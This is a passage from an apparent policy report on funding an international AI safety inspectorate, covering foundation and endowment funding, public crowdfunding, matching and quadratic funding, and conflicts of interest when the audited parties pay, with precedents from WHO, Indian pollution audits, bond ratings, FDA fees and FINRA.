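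Buffett's offer was all or nothing, which made the last pledge much more valuable. If states have already promised $90 of the $100 that a donor requires, another $10 releases the donor's $50 and so produces $60 of spending, which is worth $18 to the state that makes the pledge. Kuwait was in roughly this position in 2009. The first state to pledge can't count on the others, which may be why 15 months passed before the United States pledged. The United States also had its own strong reasons to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

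The fuel bank was easier to fund this way than an inspectorate because most of its cost came at the start. A donor could offer the example body a $75 million reserve on condition that states accounting for half of the UN scale of assessments join, and this would have the same effect as Buffett's offer. But a matching grant for salaries would have to be renewed every few years, and each time the states could wait to see whether the donor would pay anyway.

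An unconditional gift can allow states to avoid paying their dues. In 1997, the media owner Ted Turner promised $1 billion to the UN while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. Harris and Deb write that he first aimed to erase the American debt. Doing so would have shown other governments that a large state can refuse to pay and wait for a rich citizen to cover its debt. He instead gave the money to the United Nations Foundation, which he created to support UN causes. The foundation has since attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors.

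Turner did cover part of an American bill three years later. Congress had demanded a smaller American share, and many UN members had already fixed their own budgets for 2001 when they agreed to it, so Turner gave about $34 million to fill that year's gap. This helped to release much of the money that Congress had offered in return for the smaller share. The UN probably gained from the gift, but the gift also made it easier to arrange the American government's permanent discount.

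### A temporary institution paid for by foundations

Harris and Deb want foundations to create an international AI body and later hand it over to governments. In a paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they ask one or more donors for "tens of millions of dollars" to run an Interim International AI Institution for three years. It would employ 50 to 60 experts in one place. The UN could then take over the institution and its assets, if the UN's leaders agreed.

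The proposed budget is plausible for the staff alone, but too small for the full list of tasks. At the example body's rates, 55 people would cost $33 million over three years if all were ordinary employees, or $66 million if all were technical specialists. The institution would also help any legislature writing AI laws, draft a global licensing system, coordinate technical standards and build tools to detect harmful uses. It would build an international version of a planned American scheme to give researchers computing power, which could easily cost more than everything else together.

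The authors argue that foundations should go first because governments are slow and don't want to restrict their own companies before other governments restrict theirs. But they concede that private wealth is never apolitical and that the institution would eventually need a democratic mandate. Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, when he wrote the paper, so he had an obvious interest in the idea that donors should lead. Still, a body funded this way could have started drafting standards in 2024, two years before heads of government agreed just to explore creating an institution.

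As a private organisation, it would have had no legal power to enter and inspect laboratories. The UN has also set up its own scientific panel since then, so a temporary body would now be most useful for standards, an incident registry and trial audits with companies that volunteer.

The handover is the weakest part of the plan. If governments don't take over after three years, the donors have to close a working institution or keep paying. Donors who care about AI safety will probably keep paying, and governments can guess this. The donors could make a firm closing date more convincing by giving the money to a trust whose rules prevented an extension. Buffett extended his deadline three times, but he was waiting for a one-off decision and had no staff to lay off.

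### How much donors give now

Harris and Deb estimated from a directory of grants that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The directory is incomplete, so the true sum was higher. The grants they found over those six years, for everything from medical AI to education, would together have paid for the example body for only one year.

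Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety research. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical work. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. That is $100 million a year, a third of what the example body needs, but the money also has to cover education, jobs, culture and democracy.

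The clearest sign of growth is the funding of METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months, as CNBC (2026) reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because commitments may be paid out over several years. The $71 million is about seven times what the American government's testing institute gets in a year.

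Shortly before that, METR's plans were far smaller. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes three main lines of work that could each use about $5 million in 2026. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), its first large grant was about $17 million, its share of a $38 million award for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. The award came from the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects.

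Money has not yet solved METR's staffing problem. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that CNBC put METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. The example body needs 300 technical specialists. A gift could fund their salaries within weeks, but finding them would take years, and many would come from organisations like METR that already do the work.

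### What happens when donors choose, leave or collapse

The Gates Foundation is the best-known private donor with great influence in a public institution. It gave WHO $531 million in 2018–19, about 9 per cent of the budget, and only the United States gave more. Harris and Deb put its gifts between 1998 and 2023 at well over $5 billion. The foundation earmarks nearly all of this money, and more than half has gone to polio work.

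The same share of the example body's budget would be $27 million. If a donor reserved all of it for tests of whether models help people make biological weapons, more than a fifth of the $120 million testing programme would go to that one danger before the staff had made any choice. Another donor might care only about discrimination. Separate foundations already fund research on present harms and on catastrophic risks, and earmarking could make this division permanent in the body's work.

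The Gates Foundation has been a steadier donor to WHO than the United States, which withdrew while still owing it money. But in 2025 the foundation announced that it would spend all its money and close by the end of 2045.

The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security shows the risk of a field relying on one dominant donor. Estimates of its share of private funding for nuclear policy in the late 2010s range from about a third to a half. In 2021, after an outside evaluation had found no clear path to its main goal, the foundation announced that it would leave the field. It made final grants to ease the transition and left over about two years. During that time Russia invaded Ukraine, and nuclear risks were rising as the field's budget fell.

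MacArthur broke no promise, because a foundation's board can change its priorities at any time. If a donor that paid a third of the example body's costs left in the same way, the body would lose $100 million a year, more than the United States would owe on the UN scale. Its $75 million reserve would cover that loss for nine months.

The FTX Future Fund collapsed suddenly. It started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year, much of it for reducing risks from AI and pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, a day after the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

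Recipients then had to worry about money they had already received, because American bankruptcy law lets creditors try to recover gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy, and sometimes earlier ones. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to pay back $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. A safety body can limit such losses by checking where a donor's money comes from, but many professional investors had examined FTX and trusted it. It is safer to cap any one donor's share of funding and to hire permanent staff only with money already in the bank.

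### Paying from an endowment

A donor could remove the risk that it later stops giving by providing all the money at once as an endowment, a fund whose owner invests the capital and spends only part of the return. To spend $300 million a year at a rate of 5 per cent, the example body would need an endowment of $6 billion. For that income to keep its value, the investments would have to earn 5 per cent above inflation, or about 7 per cent in total. That is optimistic, so many endowments spend less than 5 per cent.

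| Version of the body | Endowment at 5% a year | At 4% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Example body, $300 million | $6 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $33 billion |

A few individuals and foundations could afford $6 billion, which is around 8 per cent of what the Gates Foundation held at the end of 2024. A donor who did not want to provide funding permanently could cover ten years with $2.3 billion, if the money earned 5 per cent a year and costs stayed flat.

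Investments can also fall in value. If the $6 billion shrank by a third, the body could spend only $200 million the next year. If it based its spending on the average value over three years, it could spend about $267 million that year, but it would have to make further cuts if prices did not recover.

A fully endowed body would not depend on any government or company for money, which may make it too independent. Governments could not use its budget to influence it if it did poor work, and would have little reason to contribute if it needed to grow. A $1 billion endowment seems a better aim. Spending 5 per cent of it a year would pay for the $50 million version, with its scientific panel and incident registry, whatever happened to the rest of the funding.

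### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Many people who could make such gifts own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when the foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The $6 billion endowment would take less than a quarter of that sum. But the foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it would be endowing an institution that inspects a company it controls.

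METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was previously open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's summary of its current rule does not mention investors, and its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

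None of this shows that METR has softened a report. Somebody who invested in Anthropic because they feared careless AI development may well want harsh tests, including of Anthropic. The more predictable problem is that such a donor will have less to give after a serious accident, when testers have most to do. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 80 per cent of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 per cent a year. If an accident halves the price of those shares, its assets fall to $6 billion and its yearly grants from $500 million to $300 million. Donors can avoid this by selling the shares before they make the gift.

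Direct gifts from AI companies have so far been small or in kind. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from several foundations and wealthy donors. The fund started with just over $10 million, enough to run the example body for 12 days.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call charitable support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and suggest a larger version of this fund. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be $10 million to $50 million for the biggest spenders. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no company hired its own. Raising $300 million at that rate would take $600 billion of AI investment a year. It is sensible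 that contributions would grow as companies built more data centres, but a company could stop paying after a bad report unless the law required it to contribute.

The largest offer so far is £200 million (about $268 million) in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for Britain's biosecurity laboratory. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also reports that Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, will contribute expertise and research support. If, for illustration, running the models costs OpenAI and Anthropic 40 pence per pound of credit, the offer costs them £80 million. The laboratory may build its tools around those models and have to pay full price once the credits run out.

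The conflict of interest is fairly mild here, because the laboratory will look for biological threats, not decide whether its donors' models are safe. But the government accepting the gift runs AISI, which tests those models. The circle of people involved is also small. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the British prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

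The example body could make even less use of such credits. The credits could cover at most its $50 million computing budget, and only for tests run on the donors' models, so it would still need $250 million in cash.

Testers have reasonable grounds for taking companies' money. Companies create much of the risk and profit from public trust in their products, and their money can arrive years before a levy does. If testers refuse it, they may have to rely on a few donors who could leave, as MacArthur did. Anthropic is already paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, because it considers the work urgent and no settled funding system exists. But in a blog post quoted by CNBC, Anthropic said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

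The argument against these gifts is that an evaluator who expects another one has a reason to avoid criticising the donor. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the same article whether an auditor would lose its business after an unfavourable report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided even when no money is involved, because no uniform rules protect the evaluators.

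A single payment in advance is therefore much safer than the same sum in yearly grants, because the donor can't take it back. The example body could accept company cash for its reserve or its first buildings, but refuse it for the salaries of people who test models. It should also refuse any gift that counts against a future levy. At the 0.13 per cent rate used earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe $176 million every year. If each pound of credit costs them 40 pence to provide, their credits for the British laboratory would be a one-off cost equal to about seven months of that levy.

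## Raising money from the public

If ten million people each gave $30, they would cover the example body's $300 million annual budget, and no single donor could threaten it by leaving. The body would need as many donations again every year, from the same people or new ones. The closest precedents are an appeal during a pandemic and the yearly appeals of an encyclopedia.

### What WHO raised during COVID-19

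In March 2020 WHO asked the general public for money for the first time. It had no means of accepting small gifts itself, so two foundations collected them in a new COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund. Conditions for fundraising were close to ideal. About half of the world's population was under some form of lockdown, the pandemic dominated the news, and celebrities promoted the fund. A tweet by Taylor Swift brought so many visitors that the fund's website crashed, according to IOD PARC's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund Joint Evaluation* (2021).

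The fund raised $71 million in its first ten days (Usher, 2020, *WHO launches crowdfund for COVID-19 response*). By the end of 2021, when it stopped fundraising, it had raised $256.2 million from about 675,700 donors, according to the WHO Foundation's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund*. That is $44 million less than the example body needs for one year. Most of the money came early, with more than $201 million in gifts and pledges by 1 May 2020 (COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund, 2020). The fund reported only $3.1 million in new money for the last three months of 2020 (COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund, 2021) and $3.8 million for the next three months.

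| Period | New money | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March to 1 May 2020 | $201 million | $4.0 million |
| May to September 2020 | $35 million | $230,000 |
| October to December 2020 | $3.1 million | $34,000 |
| January to March 2021 | $3.8 million | $42,000 |
| April to December 2021 | $13 million | $48,000 |

The example body would spend $822,000 a day. The fund raised more than that each day for about seven weeks, but by the end of the year it was raising about 4 per cent of that amount, although the pandemic was still killing thousands of people a day. IOD PARC's interviewees blamed the decline on fading solidarity, competing news and the availability of other money for vaccines. The new WHO Foundation also took over the fund in March 2021 from the UN Foundation, which had a well-established network of donors.

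Companies and other large donors probably gave most of the money. IOD PARC doesn't give a figure for companies, but it reports that $30.4 million, or 12 per cent of the total, came through online donation platforms, including staff giving schemes at large companies. Some small gifts reached the fund by other routes, such as its partners in China and Japan, so 12 per cent is not a firm upper limit for the public's share. But the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation received 32.3 million Swiss francs from 3,850 donors, an average of about 8,400 francs each. Worldwide, companies gave 44 per cent of the COVID-19 philanthropy that *Philanthropy and COVID-19* identified in 2020.

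For example, the fund's most famous event, a televised concert, brought WHO the full $55.1 million its organisers had announced, according to 3BL Media's *WHO Confirms All $55.1 Million Announced at 'One World'* (2020). That was more than a fifth of the fund's total. Lady Gaga, who put the programme together, had told viewers beforehand to put their wallets away, because she wanted the money to come from companies and rich donors before the broadcast. Appeals that did ask ordinary people for money raised far less. The YouTube star Jacksepticeye collected more than $660,000 from his fans for several COVID-19 causes during a 12-hour broadcast, according to the UN Foundation's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund*. That amount would run the example body for 19 hours.

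### Finding ten million donors every year

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shows that small donations can also be steady. It raises roughly $180 million a year from around eight million donors, or about $22 each. The example body would need a quarter more donors than that, each giving a third more.

Unlike an inspectorate, Wikimedia runs one of the most visited websites in the world and asks people for donations while they are using it. Most people wouldn't see the example body's work, especially when it succeeded, so the body would have to buy advertising or send letters. Its fundraising would probably use a larger share of contributions than Wikimedia's, which uses about 11.5 per cent. Even at that rate, the body would have to raise $339 million to have $300 million left, which would take 11.3 million donors giving $30 each.

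The example body would also have to replace donors who stop giving. American charities typically keep fewer than half of their donors from one year to the next. If 45 per cent of its ten million donors gave again, the body would have to find 5.5 million new ones every year.

Greenpeace is the best evidence that a body could raise its money from the public without a popular website. It refuses money from governments and companies and raises roughly €400 million a year worldwide from about three million supporters. But Greenpeace took decades to build that support, and it campaigns against named opponents. An inspectorate has to treat the companies it inspects fairly, so it can't raise money in the same way.

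### What the public has given for AI safety

Public appeals for AI safety have been tiny by comparison, and much of the money has come from people who give thousands of dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about AI since the early 2000s, raised about $632,000 from 263 donors in the summer of 2015, an average of $2,400 each. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, equal to 2 per cent of the example body's yearly budget.

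Online grant platforms have not yet made public giving much larger. Manifund lets anyone propose an AI safety project and anyone else fund it, but most of its money has come from a few large donors, who let chosen experts decide where it goes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which accepts gifts from the public and spends much of its money on AI safety, has also relied on large donors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to give the fund two dollars for every dollar it received from others, up to $3.5 million.

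Nobody has asked the public to fund an official international body, so these totals don't show how much people would give to one. The existing groups appeal mainly to people who already follow the subject, and most of these groups fund research or campaigning. Still, the gap is so large that the body would need a new kind of donor, and many thousands of times as many donors as MIRI had in 2015.

### Matching small gifts

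A matching offer persuades more people to give, but a larger match works no better than a smaller one. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested this in 2005 by sending letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal American nonprofit (*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, 2007). A randomly chosen third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received the same appeal with a promise that another donor would add one, two or three dollars to each dollar they gave.

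The match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. Income per letter rose by 19 per cent, from 81 to 97 cents, without counting the matching donor's money. Promising two or three dollars for each dollar given brought in no more from the public than promising one. Nearly all the gain came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the nonprofit's supporters were in a political minority. A different charity might therefore get a different result.

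Suppose the public would give the example body $30 million without a match. If the 19 per cent gain held, a one-to-one match would raise public giving to $35.7 million and cost the matching donor the same amount. A three-to-one match would cost the donor $107 million, and the public would still give $35.7 million. A foundation that planned to give $107 million anyway would lose nothing by offering it as a match, but either match would bring in only $5.7 million more from the public.

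The response rates may matter more than the match. If each letter raised 97 cents, the body would have to send 310 million letters to raise $300 million, and Karlan and List wrote to people who had already given to the same organisation.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A donor may hold back because a $30 gift is useless if too few others give. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter address this by collecting the money only if pledges reach a target. Economists call this an assurance contract.

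Suppose a project costs $2,000 and is worth $30 to each of 100 people. The organiser asks each of them to pledge $20 and returns the money if anyone declines. Everyone who pledges either gets $30 of benefit for $20 or gets the $20 back, so nobody can lose by pledging. But people who expect the project to fail have no reason to pledge, and the project fails if even one of them doesn't.

Alex Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises to pay a small bonus, say $2, to everyone who pledged if the project misses its target.

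| What the other 99 people do | Result of pledging | Result of not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | $10 | $0 |
| At least one doesn't | $2 | $0 |

Pledging is now better in both cases, so everyone should pledge, and the organiser should never have to pay the bonus. In *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses* (2017), Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested such bonuses in the laboratory and found that groups funded the shared project more often when they were promised a bonus if fundraising failed.

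The argument works only if every pledge is necessary. If 80 pledges are enough, a person who expects 80 others to pledge gains $30 by staying out and only $10 by pledging. In an appeal to ten million people, hardly anyone could believe that their own pledge would decide the result. A failed appeal could also be expensive. If the body had promised each pledger $2 and six million people pledged but the appeal still fell short of its target, somebody would have to pay them $12 million.

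All-or-nothing pledges are also better suited to launching an institution than to paying its staff each year. If an appeal in the fourth year missed its target, the institution would have to return everything it had raised, perhaps $240 million, and would have no money for salaries.

### Quadratic funding

Ordinary matching adds the same amount to a dollar from a rich donor as to a dollar from a poor one. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula that favours projects with many supporters in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). A sponsor tops up each project's donations until the project has

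(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual donations. This is called quadratic funding. If 1,000 people give $10 each, the square roots add up to about 3,162, and the project receives 3,162², or $10 million. If one person gives $10,000, the square root is 100, and the project receives 100², or $10,000. The donors gave the same total in both cases, but the sponsor adds $9.99 million to the first project and nothing to the second.

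The formula is meant to cancel out free riding. If *S* is the sum of the square roots, an extra dollar from a donor who has given *c* adds about *S* ÷ √*c* dollars to the project. With 1,000 equal donors, that is $1,000. A donor who cares only about their own benefit will therefore keep giving until another dollar spent on the project is worth √*c* ÷ *S* dollars to them. These fractions add up to one across all the donors, so the last dollar spent on the project is worth one dollar to them as a group. Economists consider that level of spending efficient.

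However, quadratic funding is a way to divide a sponsor's money, and it raises very little itself. For the example body to receive $300 million under this formula, 5,477 people would have to donate $10 each, or about $55,000 in total, and the sponsor would have to supply the other $299.9 million. If ten million people gave $30 each, the formula would require $3,000 trillion, several times the world's total wealth.

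Real schemes therefore use a fixed matching pool and divide it in proportion to what the formula would have added to each project. This limits what the sponsor pays, but one person can still pretend to be many, which is the formula's main weakness. A donor who splits $10,000 among 1,000 false identities gets the same result as 1,000 real people giving $10 each. In the table below, the pool is $1 million, projects A and B have real donors, and C is a fraud that gives to itself.

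| Project | Donors | Share of pool without C | Share of pool with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people giving $10 | $667,000 | $400,000 |
| B | 500 people giving $20 | $333,000 | $200,000 |
| C | 1 person with 1,000 identities giving $10 | – | $400,000 |

The person behind C gets back the original $10,000 along with $400,000 of the sponsor's money, at the expense of A and B.

### How Gitcoin tried to stop false donors

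Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other projects connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has used quadratic funding since 2019. It has distributed more than $60 million, about a fifth of what the example body would need for one year. Most of its matching money came from cryptocurrency organisations and wealthy donors. False identities soon became a problem, because people could use them to attract more matching money.

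One of Gitcoin's first defences was to reduce the match for pairs of donors who keep supporting the same projects. The formula adds matching money for each pair of donors. The 1,000 donors in the example form 999,000 pairs, counting each pair once in each direction, and each adds $10, which makes up the whole $9.99 million match. Gitcoin's change therefore reduces the match for a crowd of false identities with a single purpose. Their owner can respond by spreading some of their donations over other projects, but that makes the fraud more expensive.

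Gitcoin also checked donors' identities. It first gave larger matches to donors who linked a phone number or social media account, and in 2022 it introduced a digital passport that scores donors on several such proofs. Analysts and software also looked for suspicious accounts. Their estimates of the share of false donors ranged from a few per cent in some rounds to well over a tenth in others, so the checks reduced the problem but did not end it. Later rounds gave less weight to clusters of donors with similar giving habits. But a real village or university department may look like such a cluster, and stricter identity checks turn away honest donors who value their privacy.

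An AI safety body would be an attractive target for this kind of fraud because developers could afford thousands of convincing fake identities, which AI systems are good at producing. If the example body used quadratic funding to choose which outside testers receive its $10 million for laboratories, a developer could quietly direct some of that money to the most lenient one. Quadratic funding is safer for small research grants, with donors required to show government-issued identification and a low limit on what any project can receive.

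### Who gives, and what makes them give

Supporters of crowdfunding argue that having many donors makes an institution more legitimate. This argument has some merit. The COVID-19 fund had donors in more than 190 countries, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund*, and an inspectorate with such broad support could more credibly deny that it serves a few billionaires.

But donors to an AI inspectorate would be a self-selected group. Ten million donors would be about one in 800 of the world's population, and they would mostly live in rich countries, have money to spare and already worry about AI. They could not vote the inspectorate's leaders out. A government that contributes $3,000 on the UN scale may represent millions of people who would never donate.

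A large number of small donors can also distract from who supplies the money. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) examined the foundation that took over the COVID-19 fund. The foundation disclosed $82.8 million in gifts up to the end of 2023, of which 62 per cent was anonymous and just under $40 million was for its own operations. In 2023 its income fell to $16.1 million, and anonymous gifts of more than $100,000 made up 80 per cent of that. An anonymous donor to an AI safety body could be an AI developer. The body should therefore name everyone who gives more than a few thousand dollars and publish both the number of small donors and their share of its income.

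Small donors may all react to the same news, even though they give independently. On the evening in April 2020 when the American government said it would stop funding WHO, the COVID-19 fund received over $4.5 million through its website, about three times the usual amount. People give when they are angry or afraid. In 2022 volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia objected that fundraising banners made the site's finances sound more desperate than they were, and Wikimedia had to rewrite the banners.

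An evaluator that depends on donations from worried citizens has a reason to exaggerate risks, which is the opposite of the bias that company money creates. If the example body reported that a widely feared model was safe and a fifth of its donors stopped giving, it would lose $60 million. Its testers might still report honestly, but they would know that alarming findings help fund their salaries.

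Public donations, like the British Treasury's grant to AISI, would do little to change how developers behave, and they are not steady enough to pay permanent staff. The COVID-19 fund, which had a pandemic to prompt donations, collected $30.4 million online in its first 19 months. That is about $19 million a year, or 6 per cent of the example body's budget. The example body could use a sum like that for work it can stop at short notice, such as translating its reports or paying for people from poorer countries to attend its meetings.

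## Keeping those who pay from steering the overseer

The best evidence that payers can change what an overseer reports comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that they do, because testers paid by AI companies or worried donors may still report honestly.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

The most polluting kinds of factory in the Indian state of Gujarat must have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and compared them with the others over two years.

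In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall.

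Differences between the plants can't easily explain this result, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the common pool.

The changes probably reinforced each other. Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year in profit from a client that will stay for five years after a good report and leave after a bad one. A false pass is worth $2 million to the auditor. If engineers recheck a fifth of its reports, and getting caught costs it a licence worth $4 million, the expected penalty is $800,000, so lying is still profitable. Rechecks alone would deter this auditor only if they covered more than half of its reports. If someone other than the client assigns the auditor, a bad report no longer loses it a client, and even occasional rechecks make honesty the better choice.

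An AI tester has more room for judgement than a pollution auditor. For example, it can give a model fewer attempts at a dangerous task or decide that a worrying answer doesn't count. A recheck might not expose such leniency, so the choice of tester probably matters even more for AI. But AI testers publish reports that other experts read, which gives them reputations to protect.

### Who pays for bond ratings

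Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

When only Moody's charged bond issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to the same level. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring S&P larger fees or that came from weaker borrowers, where the conflict of interest was greatest. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so the rise is unlikely to mean that the bonds had become safer.

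Higher ratings can still be more accurate. Samuel Bonsall studied the same changes in *The Impact of Issuer-pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* (2014) and found that ratings became more informative about borrowers' later performance when issuers paid. A likely reason is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. AI developers might also be more open with testers they choose, so a body that chooses the testers for them needs a legal right to the information.

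The conflict became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis, when top-rated mortgage securities collapsed. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to such securities. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. It was hard to take that choice away from the companies that benefited from it, even after the crisis and with a majority of senators in favour.

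### Drug review fees and their deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992. Congress introduced the fees because the FDA had too few staff to review new drugs quickly, and patients with AIDS and other serious illnesses were waiting. In the 2026 financial year, a company paid about $4.7 million for an application with clinical trial data and a smaller annual fee for each approved product. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on human drugs.

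Congress renews the fees every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its commitments with the industry, including how fast it will decide on applications. Its main goals are to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. A drug isn't automatically approved when the FDA misses a deadline, but if the FDA misses deadlines often, it has a harder time at the next renewal.

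The fees did speed up approvals. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), by the US General Accounting Office. For safety reasons, drug companies later withdrew 3.5 per cent of the drugs approved under the fee system, compared with 3.1 per cent of those approved before it. So few drugs were withdrawn that this small difference could easily be due to chance.

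Faster approval also saves lives. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a review deadline. The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were about five times as high for these drugs as for those approved at other times, and they were also more likely to receive serious new safety warnings.

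FDA staff disputed the study, partly because it had misclassified some drugs. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the pattern remained. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would make the deadline look worse than it is. In a later study, Carpenter and other co-authors compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved just after it. They again found more safety problems among those approved just before, which makes it less likely that the difficulty of the drugs explains the pattern.

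The fees can't fully explain this difference, because companies paid them for drugs on both sides of the deadline. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes. But the industry got to negotiate the deadlines because the FDA needed its money. An AI safety body could avoid much of this harm by accepting compulsory fees without promising the payers anything in return.

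The fees also influenced which work the FDA did. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring side effects after approval. The General Accounting Office found that a shrinking share of the FDA's staff and money went to its other activities. The AI equivalent would be a levy that paid for testing before release but not for investigating incidents afterwards.

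### The self-regulator for American brokers

The companies' main model for an AI overseer is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines more than 3,000 firms and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. FINRA raises over $1 billion a year, mainly by charging firms on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. A firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so it can't reduce its bill by choosing a gentler examiner.

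FINRA's board has more public governors than industry governors, though member firms elect some of the industry governors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that public governors can also develop conflicts of interest, which can gradually move a board away from the public's priorities.

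FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms that way, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms on securities lawsuits. Bennett's criticism carries more weight because he used to run FINRA's enforcement.

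Industry money gives FINRA more staff than Congress might have paid for. In the early 2010s, the SEC, whose budget Congress sets, examined only about a tenth of investment advisers a year. About half of brokerage firms, which FINRA also examines, were examined each year. Frequent examinations by an industry-funded body may protect investors better than infrequent ones by an independent agency.

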